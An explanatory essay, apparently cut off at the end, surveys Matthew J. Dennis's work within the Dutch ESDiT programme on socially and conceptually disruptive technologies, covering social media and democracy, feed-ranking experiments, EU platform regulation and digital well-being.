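# Matthew J. Dennis's work on socially disruptive technologies

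## The research programme and what it means by disruption

Matthew J. Dennis is a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology and an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology. He received a joint doctorate from Monash and Warwick in 2019 and was a research fellow at TU Delft until 2021. According to his university profile, he specialises in the ethics of artificial intelligence, algorithmic fairness and the future of work, and his recent publications concern how people can live well with new technologies. He is also a senior researcher in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a large Dutch research programme. He coordinates its work connecting philosophy with science and engineering, together with Wijnand IJsselsteijn, an Eindhoven professor who studies how people interact with technology.

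Both men also worked on a report for the city of Amsterdam about a navigation app. In *Driving for Values*, Turèl, Geiser and colleagues (2024) tested versions of a voluntary app that offers drivers "social routes", chosen for factors such as air quality and neighbourhood livability. In seven studies with about 65 participants, they examined how each version affected drivers' sense of choosing for themselves. They treated whether people would use the app and whether it is morally acceptable as separate questions. Their recommendations, summarised in AMS Institute's *Aligning traffic with public values is complex*, include offering such routes only where the social benefit justifies any loss of autonomy, and letting citizens help decide which values the app promotes.

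ESDiT is big for a project in philosophy. As the University of Twente announced in *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, the researchers won €17.9 million from Gravitation, a scheme of the Dutch education ministry that pays for ten years of research. No philosophy project had won Gravitation money before. Five universities lead the programme (Twente, Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Wageningen), and Leiden University and the University Medical Center Utrecht take part. A job advertisement, AcademicTransfer's *Research Programme Manager*, puts the combined budget at €27 million, the number of researchers at over 100 and the running time at January 2020 to December 2029. (Eindhoven's own project database has 2019 to 2028.)

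*Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023), an introductory book written by members of the programme, sets out their approach in six chapters. The first defines the terms, the next four are case studies of social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs, and the last returns to theory. Dennis is a contributing author of the chapter on social media and democracy. He is not one of the book's eight editors and did not co-write the first or last chapter, so the framework described below is his colleagues' work. Jeroen Hopster drafted the pages that define social disruption, and Guido Löhr drafted those that define conceptual disruption.

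### Social disruption

In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues define a social disruption as a change that prevents an important part of human society from continuing as before, and so causes disorder or upheaval. Their first example is the contraceptive pill. Once women could delay pregnancy or decide against it, families shrank, more women went into law and medicine, and people married later, including people who never used the pill. They acknowledge that other social factors also contributed. They also think that a technology seldom disrupts anything by itself, and that the disruptor is usually a wider system of devices, people and institutions.

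In business, "disruption" has a narrower sense, which comes from Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. As Hopster (2021) explains in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, Christensen meant a product that existing customers at first judge to be worse. It finds buyers at the edge of the market because it is cheaper, smaller or simpler, then challenges the established firms. Christensen's favourite example was the small floppy disk. He did not count Uber as disruptive because it sells much the same service as a taxi.

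Hopster uses the floppy disk to show what this theory leaves out. The disk disrupted an industry, but it did not alter the nature of work, affect political structures or challenge any basic concept. A "deep disruption", by contrast, calls into question what people had treated as fixed about human nature, society or the natural world. Hopster proposes seven criteria for judging how disruptive a technology is. Depth is the central one, and the others include the range of domains the technology affects, the strength of feeling it provokes and the moral weight of its effects.

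A technology can be influential without being disruptive. Societies rely heavily on wastewater treatment, but Hopster classes it as a "socially sustaining technology" because it keeps existing practices going. Green energy is harder to classify, because it lets people carry on with energy-hungry lives but also upsets a dependence on fossil fuels that goes back to the Industrial Revolution. Hopster counts it as disruptive because a technology need only upset some important equilibrium. That standard is fairly easy to meet, and whether a technology meets it depends mostly on what counts as "important", about which people will disagree.

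The framework's position on whether disruption is bad has changed. In 2021 Hopster held that it could be good, bad or mixed. In *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) propose a new definition and now see disruption itself as a burden, because people find it harder to get their moral bearings and coordinate with one another, and some groups have fewer resources for coping than others. This burden counts against a disruptive technology, though the technology may eventually contribute to moral progress.

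Van de Poel and colleagues sort disruptions into three domains. The human domain covers people's capacities, experience and self-understanding. The domain of society covers institutions, culture and politics. They stress that disruptions in this domain can affect some groups more severely than others, as when a bank uses a biased AI system to decide who gets a mortgage. The domain of nature covers other animals and the environment, with gene editing and climate engineering as the main cases. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the domains are loose. For example, an artificial womb that separated pregnancy from the female body would also change family life.

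### Conceptual disruption

The programme's more distinctive claim is that technology can also unsettle the concepts people use to judge it. Van de Poel and colleagues define conceptual disruption as a challenge to the meaning of a concept, which may prompt its revision. It often accompanies social disruption but can occur without it. Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) give the example of the archaea in the closing chapter, *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*. Biologists came to recognise this group of microbes as a kingdom of its own, which considerably changed the concepts of biology without disrupting society.

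The standard case is the mechanical ventilator, invented in the mid-twentieth century. Until then, the usual signs of death had mostly occurred together, because when the brain failed, breathing stopped, and soon the heart did too. A patient on a ventilator could have a beating heart and working lungs but no brain activity and no response to anything. Doctors had the medical facts about such a patient but could not settle whether the patient was dead or alive, which affected, among other things, whether surgeons were permitted to take organs for transplantation. A medical committee considered several options, including a new definition of death, weighed the ethical consequences of each, and proposed a new concept, brain death. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, makes the moral side of this case explicit by arguing that established concepts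 guide action, so people who are no longer sure how to apply a concept can also become unsure what to do.

A conceptual gap, one of three types of conceptual disruption, opens when no existing concept is adequate to a new thing. Van de Poel and colleagues illustrate it with social robots and voice assistants. People get upset when somebody kicks a robot. That reaction would make sense if the robot were a person, but "person" has traditionally meant a human being, and a robot may lack free will or intentions. Critics also want companies to redesign voice assistants that have female voices and answer insults politely, because such assistants may encourage misogyny. It would be improper to treat a person as something to redesign responsibly. No familiar concept covers something that people sympathise with as they would with a person but also expect companies to design well.

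In a conceptual overlap, two conflicting concepts both seem to apply to the same thing. Two concepts can also apply without conflict, as when a tomato is both red and round. But a genetically modified tomato appears to be both natural and artificial, and in Western thought those concepts have conflicting associations. People tend to think of natural things as healthy but also wild and dangerous. They expect artificial things to be less healthy but safer, and they hold somebody responsible for them. The example is perhaps weaker than the ventilator, because the authors say that selective breeding had blurred the line between natural and artificial long before genetic engineering. Genetic engineering seems to have made an old overlap harder to ignore.

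Conceptual misalignment is the least obvious type, because people can still apply their concepts without difficulty, even though those concepts no longer fit their values or their other concepts. Suppose a military drone, programmed to choose its own targets, mistakes a civilian building for a military one and attacks it. On the traditional view, nobody is responsible for what they could not control. The commander did not control the choice of target, and perhaps the designers did not either. The drone lacks the awareness of its own actions that responsibility usually requires. Applying the concepts correctly may therefore lead to the conclusion that nobody is responsible, which many people find unacceptable. Van de Poel and colleagues mention two possible responses. People could give up the conviction that such responsibility gaps are always bad, or they could revise the concept of control,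 as philosophers have done with the notion of "meaningful human control", a standard that autonomous systems would have to meet so that humans remain responsible for them.

Hopster and colleagues concede that what one person calls a gap, another may call an overlap. Social robots reappear in the closing chapter, first as an overlap, because they seem both alive and lifeless, and then as a possible misalignment, because treating a robot as a being whose interests matter morally may come naturally and still be a mistake. The label affects the response, since someone who sees a gap will want a new concept, while someone who sees an overlap may only want a rule for choosing between two old ones.

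Disruption also depends on the concepts a community starts with. Hopster and colleagues point out that a lifelike robot is less puzzling to people who already ascribe agency to objects, and that legal rights for a river disrupt Western ideas of legal personhood much more than Māori ones. Some concepts also change without disruption, when people extend them to a new area. Hopster and colleagues call this "silent" change, and one of their examples is "digital well-being", which Dennis has written about a good deal. By the programme's own account, then, the central concept in that work is not obviously a disrupted one.

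A disrupted concept does not have to change. In the book, Van de Poel and colleagues say that reflection may give good reasons to keep a concept as it is, or just to make it more precise. This is more cautious than what the programme's leader, Philip Brey, told the University of Twente when the grant came through in 2019, which was that philosophers must update their basic concepts and values before they can use them to study technology. Hopster and colleagues add a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls between a concept, such as justice, and people's conceptions, or specific interpretations, of it. A technology may upset a conception without upsetting the concept, and they think social media may have done this with the democratic public sphere.

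### Conceptual engineering

When a concept needs work, the programme's preferred method is conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts so that they serve people better. Conceptual engineers may alter a concept, replace it or introduce a new one. They ask what a concept ought to mean, whereas the older method of conceptual analysis aims to find out what it already means.

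Hopster and colleagues illustrate the process with the demotion of Pluto. People had always assumed that there were only a few planets, but better instruments revealed many objects of about Pluto's size beyond Neptune, and astronomers expected to find hundreds more. The International Astronomical Union could have accepted hundreds of planets, but it redefined "planet" to exclude the new objects and Pluto. In this process, a challenge arises, someone decides how to respond, and the new usage then has to catch on. The authors note that it is an open question who should decide. Experts may be entitled to settle what a planet is, but it is less clear that they may settle what a parent is.

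A well-known objection, which goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, is that redefining a word changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Hopster and colleagues agree that it changes the subject, but they say the astronomers did this when they redefined "planet", and science is better for it. This reply is easier to accept for planets than for moral concepts. If a new notion of control makes the commander responsible for the drone's mistake, a critic can still ask whether the commander deserves blame in the old sense, which was the question people cared about.

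### An application to learning robots

*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) applies part of the framework to AI. It takes the term "socially disruptive technologies" from the 2023 book and uses it for robots capable of open-ended learning, which keep acquiring skills their designers did not foresee. Dennis is not a co-author. The paper does not use the framework's ideas of gaps and overlaps, and by "misalignment" it means a mismatch between a robot's behaviour and human values, rather than between a concept and human values as in the book.

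Van Lier and colleagues think the usual proposal, to align such robots with human values as closely as possible, cannot fully succeed. Engineers are not able to build a robot that is itself a moral agent, and if they did, its values might differ from ours. If they instead give the robot a set of values, somebody must have the authority to choose them, and the values may conflict, change over time or prove too complex to encode. Even a closely aligned robot might learn something unacceptable. They therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and answer that it must be limited, justified (which depends partly on who bears it) and open to reassessment. They compare this to a playground, where children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Developers would first test a robot and match it to a suitable setting. It would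 then learn under supervision in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, and only after that enter private homes, within limits fixed at the earlier stage.

The authors call full alignment impossible both in theory and in practice, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that people will probably go on disagreeing about values and that engineers may fail to encode them. That is enough to support the proposal, since some risk would remain either way.

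## The 2023 chapter on social media and democracy

Elena Ziliotti, a political philosopher at TU Delft, led the work on the book's second chapter, *Social Media and Democracy* (Ziliotti and colleagues, 2023), which she wrote with Patricia Reyes Benavides, Arthur Gwagwa and Dennis. According to the chapter's first footnote, Ziliotti coordinated the contributions, did the final editing and wrote the first version of the conceptual argument (Section 2.3) and its implications (Section 2.4). Reyes Benavides and Gwagwa each drafted part of Section 2.2, on social disruption. Dennis wrote the first version of the introduction (Section 2.1) and contributed to the final editing. All four approved the text, but the argument about the concept of democracy is primarily Ziliotti's.

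The examples clearly match the other authors' interests. According to Open Book Publishers, Ziliotti works on Confucian political theory, Reyes Benavides on climate activists' use of internet platforms, and Gwagwa on domination in technological relations between the Global South and richer or more powerful countries.

Section 2.1 begins by distinguishing Web 1.0, where people retrieved information and communicated by separate means, from Web 2.0, which combines the two. On Facebook's newsfeed, users comment on a post, a recommender system sorts what each of them sees, and the original poster can reply. The main political example is Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, which used new social media accounts to mobilise many voters who had been disconnected from politics. The section acknowledges that the prospect of a first Black president also mattered. It then calls the campaign a cautionary tale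 for progressives without saying what went wrong. Presumably the point is that any campaign can use the same targeting. Dennis considers the benefits and threats of social media together in this section, and the rest of the chapter mostly does the same.

### Three levels of social disruption

The first level is relations among citizens, where a platform's features shape how people can take part in politics. Facebook offers a fixed set of emoji reactions, and other platforms limit the length of a text or video, so users compress complicated ideas to fit. The authors borrow the term "circumscribed creativity" to describe how people invent new forms of political expression within limits that designers have set.

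In national politics, social media made it cheap to publish and circulate information, and editors and fact-checkers lost much of their influence over which sources people trust. Ziliotti and her co-authors think this gave independent journalists and under-represented groups more of a voice, but also made the electorate more polarised. They also think political power has changed, for example because leaders can now address voters directly, which strengthens leaders and weakens parties. They say a better algorithm might reduce polarisation but would not solve the problem of stronger leaders and weaker parties.

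At the international level, platforms bring together strangers who know little about each other's backgrounds. After the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, people around the world reacted on Twitter in real time. A study cited in the chapter found that many users made sense of the attack through stereotypes, which aroused hostility between secular and Muslim groups. The chapter also cites a paper by Steffen Steinert and Dennis on the emotions that platforms can spread. But platforms' international reach has also allowed movements such as Fridays for Future to mobilise people in many countries without a formal organisation.

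### Experiments on feeds and polarisation

The chapter's claims about polarisation and filter bubbles (feeds so tailored that they distort a user's idea of what others think) are the easiest to test. They rest on older work, mainly books by Eli Pariser (2011) and Cass Sunstein (2017). Researchers have since run large randomised experiments on real feeds.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies done without a platform's cooperation. It involved 9,386 American adults who had installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another inserted news from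 credible outlets with different political leanings.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five alternatives, an index of this polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, though Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. The sample leaned towards the Democrats, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phones still showed the usual feeds.

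Earlier results are mixed. Experiments with Meta on Facebook and Instagram restored chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation. Showing people less from like-minded sources is the change most relevant to filter bubbles. Piccardi and colleagues, whose work Stray and colleagues summarise, reduced the gap by 2.1 points in ten days by moving hostile political posts down users' feeds on X. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), moving such posts up had the opposite effect.

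Ranking can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents, and the chapter's cautious remark that a different algorithm may limit polarisation has held up fairly well. Its stronger claim, that social media led to a more polarised electorate, is harder to support with these experiments, because changing a feed for six months cannot show what fifteen years of social media did to parties, newspapers and politicians. However, the chapter's conceptual argument does not depend on polarisation.

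### The argument about the demos

Two concepts matter here. The public sphere is the communicative space in which citizens form opinions and define common problems, and the demos is the people who rule, which in a modern state means all the citizens. In numbered steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. In a democracy, the demos rules itself.
2. The political agenda takes shape in the public sphere.
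3. Social media opens that sphere to non-citizens, who have equal access to its debates.
4. Non-citizens can therefore significantly influence the business of government.
5. The public sphere is now international while the demos is still national, so the two concepts no longer match.

Ziliotti and her co-authors ask whether "government by the people" is still achievable if people, companies and organisations outside a country can join the debates that set its agenda. In the programme's terms, this problem is a conceptual misalignment.

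The argument depends heavily on the step from equal access to significant influence. Anyone may publish a post, but it may reach almost nobody. Language keeps many outsiders away, as the authors acknowledge, and the ranking systems they describe in the previous section do not distribute attention equally. Some outsiders can have influence, such as a foreign government that pays for a campaign or the company that owns the platform. But their influence comes from money or ownership, and they would have it even if ordinary foreigners could not post.

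Influencing opinion is also different from ruling. Non-citizens still cannot vote, and a citizen who changes her mind after reading a foreigner's argument has still made up her own mind. The argument that such influence threatens self-rule needs a further premise, that controlling the agenda is itself part of ruling. This premise is plausible, but the chapter seems to assume it and does not argue for it.

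The chapter answers the objection that foreigners have always influenced national debates. It concedes that hardly any society was ever closed, but argues that social media has opened the public sphere to an unprecedented degree. That seems right about the number of people who can take part, but the chapter gives no measure of how much influence outsiders have gained. A difference of degree may also call for better rules rather than new concepts. This fits Hopster and colleagues' more cautious view that social media may have upset only a conception of the public sphere.

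If the public sphere and the demos really no longer match, one could revise either concept. The chapter mentions a proposal by the media scholar Ingrid Volkmer to rethink the public sphere for a globalised world, but it does not propose a new concept. In the book's introduction, van de Poel and colleagues consider widening the demos, though for a different reason. Climate engineering could harm future generations and other species, which have no say in its use.

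According to the chapter, the mismatch is especially serious for people who see democracy as a way of life as well as a set of institutions. The American philosopher John Dewey traced his country's democracy to small communities whose members shared their work, schools and town meetings. Several Confucian political theorists build on the similarity between Dewey's view and the Confucian belief that people cultivate themselves through community. If many shared experiences are now global, it is unclear whether this kind of democracy is still possible.

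### Baba Jukwa

The chapter's most detailed case of a transnational public is Baba Jukwa, an anonymous Facebook account that published allegations of state corruption in Zimbabwe. In discussing law, the chapter uses this case to show that a government's loss of control can protect dissidents.

The chapter's source is Karekwaivanane (2019), *‘Tapanduka Zvamuchese’*, whose title is a slogan of the page and means "we have rebelled completely". He followed the page during the 2013 election campaign, did fieldwork in Zimbabwe and later reread all of its roughly 533 posts. The chapter dates the page to January 2013 and gives it over 100,000 followers, but Karekwaivanane reports that it opened on 23 March and had 317,000 followers by election day, 31 July, compared with about 112,000 for President Robert Mugabe and about 95,000 for the main challenger, Morgan Tsvangirai.

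Whoever ran the page claimed to be a disillusioned insider of the ruling party, ZANU-PF, and wanted it to lose. The state controlled much of the media and policed public speech, so many followers used pseudonyms to speak freely. Some followers lived abroad, which fits the claim that social media extends a public sphere across borders. But at least some of them were Zimbabweans, and one comment urged those in the diaspora to act because officials had denied thousands of them a postal vote. These people lived outside the country but still belonged to its demos, so in their case the page brought the public sphere closer to the demos.

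A better example of non-citizens joining a foreign debate came in July, when Baba Jukwa alleged, without offering proof, that Malawi's president, Joyce Banda, had agreed to help ZANU-PF win in exchange for a stake in Zimbabwe's diamonds. Zimbabweans flooded Banda's Facebook page with protests, and when somebody disabled posting there, they wrote in the comments instead. Banda eventually told them to stop spreading rumours. The Zimbabweans, who were the foreigners here, had gained the attention of a head of state they could not otherwise have reached. Karekwaivanane does not suggest that they changed Malawian policy.

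ZANU-PF won the election, which shows that a page can have a large audience without much political power. The page may still have had some influence, because many people believed the party had rigged the vote. Karekwaivanane calls its democratic significance "ambiguous". The page gave people somewhere to criticise the state, but some of the discussion turned into hate speech, and the page's conspiracy theories made a divided party look invincible, which may have discouraged people from voting.

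### Four implications

Ziliotti and her co-authors draw consequences for designers, philosophers, lawyers and political campaigners. Designers' choices are political even when they seem merely technical, because features such as the length of a post affect how citizens form their preferences. Ziliotti and her co-authors also discuss a proposal to give citizens' juries a part in platforms' main policy decisions. They think this may help, but note that democracies also accept institutions without direct electoral control, such as the US Supreme Court, and that the deeper problem may be a lack of effective regulation.

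They argue that philosophers cannot produce useful theories of democracy without considering technology. Philosophers also need to rethink the line between private and public life, and the idea that people reason morally by setting aside their own circumstances. For law and security, the main question is whether sovereignty still means the same thing when a government cannot shield its citizens from outside influence. Political methods have changed more visibly, as leaders have new ways of reaching voters and activists now plan their protests partly for an online audience.

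### Whether only a global response can work

On regulation, the authors make the chapter's boldest practical claim, that an effective response "can be only global". They argue that national rules risk being ineffective because such rules cannot govern information that people produce abroad. This reason is too weak to support the conclusion, since rules that risk being ineffective might still work.

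The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a useful test because it is regional but applies to companies based elsewhere. It also avoids some of the difficulty, because regulators can require a platform to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for people in the EU, rather than having to control everyone who posts from abroad.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted the company's proposed remedies in July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). That month it also fined AliExpress, a Chinese-owned marketplace, €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, its largest DSA fine up to then (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). The Commission has also obtained promises from Meta that should make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to report illegal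 content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

Other cases are still open. In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its feed would show users one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the finding has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. TikTok calls the finding "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). In December the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover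 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

A regional authority can evidently make foreign companies change how they operate, so "only global" is too strong. Yet none of these cases is mainly about foreigners' influence on a country's politics, which was the chapter's concern. The EU also has a market that companies do not want to lose, but it still faces resistance. The US government has said it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A smaller country would have much less leverage. The chapter's pessimistic conclusion may be justified for Zimbabwe even if it is not for the EU.

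Patberg (2025) argues in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* that debates of this kind need to start with what platforms should do for democracy. Reformers rarely establish this before they propose publicly funded platforms, platforms that users and workers own together, or stricter laws for private ones. Patberg describes five possible uses: informing citizens, hosting deliberation, supporting activism, holding votes and telling representatives what people want. These uses can conflict, since a state-run platform might be good for calm deliberation but bad for activists who want to change the state.

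Patberg's own answer draws on Jürgen Habermas, who distinguishes the centre of a political system, where institutions make binding decisions, from its periphery, where citizens raise problems. Patberg argues that institutions have become unresponsive, so reform should above all help people in the periphery to organise and put pressure on the centre. He cites the reaction to Musk's purchase of Twitter as evidence that citizens already expect this of platforms, but he relies on a few commentators, who may not speak for most users.

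Patberg's question matters for the 2023 chapter because he counts activism by non-citizens among the things that can make platforms valuable to democracy. Ziliotti and her co-authors also welcome cross-border solidarity, but in their conceptual argument they treat the same openness as a strain on self-government. Whether it needs correcting depends on what platforms are for. Patberg allows that some harms, such as disinformation that incites violence, need attention whatever platforms are for, and most of the DSA cases seem to involve harms of that kind.

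### The charge of Eurocentrism

Ratan Sarkar, of Tezpur University in India, reviewed the whole book in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. Sarkar (2025) praises its classification of conceptual disruptions and finds the social media chapter persuasive about the damage to ideals of deliberative democracy. But he considers the book Eurocentric. Most contributors work at Dutch universities, the frameworks are largely Western, and the references to Ubuntu, Māori and Buddhist thought seem to him supplementary. He also finds the empirical grounding uneven and wants a clearer method for studying conceptual disruption empirically, perhaps with social scientists. The chapter's treatment of polarisation supports his criticism of the empirical grounding, since it cites books where it could have weighed experiments.

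The editors partly anticipated the first criticism. In a section of the introduction that Ziliotti wrote, van de Poel and colleagues say they do not believe that the book is "immune to Eurocentrism". They also describe an analysis of social media in African societies as "key" to the second chapter's argument, because many African communities debate politics on foreign-owned platforms that face very weak national checks.

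The chapter contains no such analysis. Its only developed African case, a paragraph on Baba Jukwa, comes after the conceptual argument and illustrates a benefit of weak state control. Sarkar says that the chapter "gestures toward African contexts", but the page he cites for this is in the introduction. The criticism should not be overstated, since the chapter also discusses Confucian theory, Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement and Indigenous campaigns in the Americas. Still, the missing analysis would have strengthened the argument about the demos. If a foreign company owns the platform where a country debates its politics, and the country's institutions cannot hold that company to account, then somebody outside the demos has power over its public sphere, however little influence ordinary foreigners' posts may have.

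## Emotion, attention and well-being online, 2021 to 2026

Most of Dennis's writing on social media focuses more on users' digital well-being than on democracy. Digital well-being means living well with, and partly through, digital technologies. His interest in it comes partly from ancient ethics. In an interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2020), he pointed out that the Stoics valued focused, uncluttered attention, so app developers have found it easy to apply their techniques to life online.

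### Advice on using screens less

In April 2020, as lockdowns moved work and social life online, the Center for Humane Technology, an American lobbying group, published eight guidelines for digital well-being. It advised people to plan their time online, to remember that advertisers are the platforms' real customers, and to notice what they were feeling when they picked up their phones. Dennis (2021), in *Digital well-being under pandemic conditions*, thinks that such rules may help a little but that the group underestimates "persuasive technologies", the features that designers build to keep people clicking and scrolling. Rules that rely on self-control are a poor defence if these features work by getting round it.

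Dennis considers two alternatives to rules. Philosophers such as Shannon Vallor want people to develop virtues suited to life online, which might go deeper than following rules. But surroundings often influence behaviour more than character does, and it is as easy to blame people for a weak character as for breaking a rule. Designers could instead build platforms that support well-being. This would take some of the burden off users, but it risks paternalism because the platform would be steering them, even if towards a good life. Dennis concludes that a full theory needs rules, character and design together. He says less about what to do when they conflict, for example whether users should be able to switch off a setting that protects them.

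Later that year, in *Towards a Theory of Digital Well-Being* (2021), Dennis called the usual approach the "McDonald's Model". On his account, fast-food companies escaped regulation by conceding that their food could be unhealthy and telling customers to eat it in moderation. He sees the same pattern in the tools that Google launched in 2018. A user sets a daily limit for an app, and when the time runs out she can choose one more minute, five more minutes or "ignore limit". Because she is supposed to regulate herself, she is responsible for the result and the company avoids responsibility. If she fails, other people can blame her and she may feel guilty. More surprisingly, Dennis claims that the CHT, which campaigns against companies like Google, gives advice based on the same assumptions.

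Google reported that people with app timers kept to their goals 97% of the time. Dennis doubts this, partly from his own experience, but offers no alternative figure. He also accepts that the evidence on whether social media is harmful or addictive is mixed, so he overstates the case when he says that moderation is "beyond the volition of most users". Advice does not have to imply blame, either. A doctor can tell patients to stay out of the midday sun without excusing anyone else from responsibility, and the CHT also lobbies for changes in policy, as Dennis acknowledges. His complaint is more convincing against the companies, which provide timers but also build the features that make people need them.

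Most of this is a moral argument for a better way of thinking about digital well-being, and it would apply to any product that its makers design to be hard to put down. One part does look like conceptual disruption. "Moderation" assumes that people can balance time online against time offline. Once they need a connection to pay for groceries or find their way, it is no longer clear what counts as time off. Dennis suggests keeping some services offline and designing more platforms around sound, so that people could stay connected without staring at a screen. (He admits in a note that podcasts can be compulsive too.)

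### Emotional affordances

In *Emotions and Digital Well-Being*, Steinert and Dennis (2022) examine how a platform's design affects what its users feel. Dennis's funding came from Gravitation, the scheme that pays for ESDiT, though ESDiT does not appear in the funding note.

The paper builds on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that an environment offers to a particular creature. A cave affords shelter, and an outstretched hand affords shaking, but only among people who greet each other that way. Steinert and Dennis define emotional affordances as relational properties of social media that are likely to induce an emotional state or emotion-related behaviour. These affordances depend on the user as well as the platform, so a designer cannot fix what a button will afford to everyone. Steinert and Dennis discuss four, which make emotions or emotional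 content easy to express, share, consume and evaluate.

The "like" button involves all of them. It makes reacting nearly effortless, and in 2016 Facebook added emojis for feelings such as love, sadness and anger. Users have to choose the closest option, and there is no button for remorse or embarrassment. The platform counts the reactions and displays the total, turning an expression of feeling into a public score. In a brain-scanning study that Steinert and Dennis cite, Lauren Sherman and colleagues found that seeing many likes on photos engaged teenagers' reward circuits. The teenagers were also more likely to endorse a photo that already had many likes. A post with a high score therefore attracts more attention, and more people share and evaluate it.

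Steinert and Dennis explain why this matters for well-being by distinguishing two conceptions of it. On the hedonic conception, a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. On the eudaimonic conception, which goes back to Aristotle, it goes well if the person flourishes, for instance by achieving goals that matter to her. Unpleasant emotions can help a person flourish. Guilt may lead her to behave better, and dissatisfaction may be a sign that something in her life needs to change. Likes give pleasure and can encourage a person to pursue a worthwhile activity, but someone who comes to depend on them may give it up when the likes stop. Counting reactions also discourages people from engaging more deeply with what others feel. Steinert and Dennis say that most platforms work as if they were designed around the hedonic conception, and they recommend designing for flourishing instead.

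The hedonic conception is probably not to blame. Steinert and Dennis cite studies linking exposure to other people's curated lives with envy, depression and lower subjective well-being, and a platform that causes these fails by a hedonist's standard too. Companies pursue traffic and profit, as Steinert and Dennis themselves say, and pleasure is only one way to get them. The eudaimonic conception makes a difference in other cases, where users are content but have stopped doing something they value, or where a norm of cheerful posting discourages them from admitting to unhappiness that is useful. The paper has less evidence about those cases. It does not propose a redesigned like button, and it ends with the hopeful suggestion that designing for flourishing would help platforms retain their users.

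Philosophers have argued over pleasure and flourishing since antiquity. Steinert and Dennis prefer flourishing for reasons, such as the unpleasantness of getting fit, that have little to do with social media. They are recommending an existing conception of well-being on its merits, which is consistent with Hopster and colleagues' classification of "digital well-being" as a silent change.

### A Confucian account

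Most theories of digital well-being consider how online interactions, such as likes, affect each person separately. In *Living Well Together Online* (2023), Dennis and Elena Ziliotti argue that these theories help to explain how people regulate their own use but solve only part of the problem, because ethicists also need to understand how platforms connect people. TU Delft's research portal links the paper to the ESDiT project.

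Dennis and Ziliotti draw their positive account from Confucian ethics, which holds that people need a partner, a family, a society and a nation to flourish, and that their roles in these relationships partly define who they are. Confucian thinkers also give practical advice on cultivating those roles, and Dennis and Ziliotti identify the ideas that seem most promising for social media design.

Suppose a retired teacher comments on a former pupil's post. Someone who holds an individual theory of well-being would ask whether the exchange leaves each of them happier or more in control of their time. A Confucian would also ask whether it helps them be a good teacher and a good pupil to one another. A platform that labels everybody a "friend" or "follower" gives them little help with that. But Aristotle also thought people need friends and a political community, so a reader could accept the criticism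 of individual theories without adopting the Confucian answer.

*Social Media and Confucian Way of Life*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, describes a difficulty for this account. A role can guide someone's behaviour only if she knows whom she is dealing with. On social media she usually has to imagine her audience, and an imagined audience is too vague for her to know which role to take. Even if she guesses well, she cannot take into account her relationship to others who may be reading. The post's author thinks the same problem affects rites, the shared forms of conduct that are also central to Confucian life. Closed groups would avoid much of this problem because their members can know who is present. But that would limit the Confucian proposal to the parts of social media that most resemble ordinary company, leaving the problem unsolved for public feeds.

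The objection is a better example of conceptual disruption than the paper's argument. Dennis and Ziliotti recommend an old conception of flourishing because it accounts for relationships that theories focused on the individual neglect. If the blog post is right, social media makes the Confucian concept of a role hard to apply, since a user can address a mother, an employer and a stranger in the same message.

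Borrowing from Confucianism also has political implications. Wong had earlier asked in *Confucian Social Media* whether liberal criticism of China's internet policy still holds if the country's internet rests on Confucian values and those values are legitimate. Designers who want to support people's roles would have to decide which relationships matter and how much authority to give parents, teachers or the state.

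### Freedom and practice in the attention economy

The attention economy is the business model that treats human attention as a resource to capture and sell. In the paper *Attention as Practice* (Bombaerts, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), Dennis and eight co-authors, led by his Eindhoven colleague Gunter Bombaerts, describe the dominant criticism of this model as libertarian because it concerns the freedom of the individual user.

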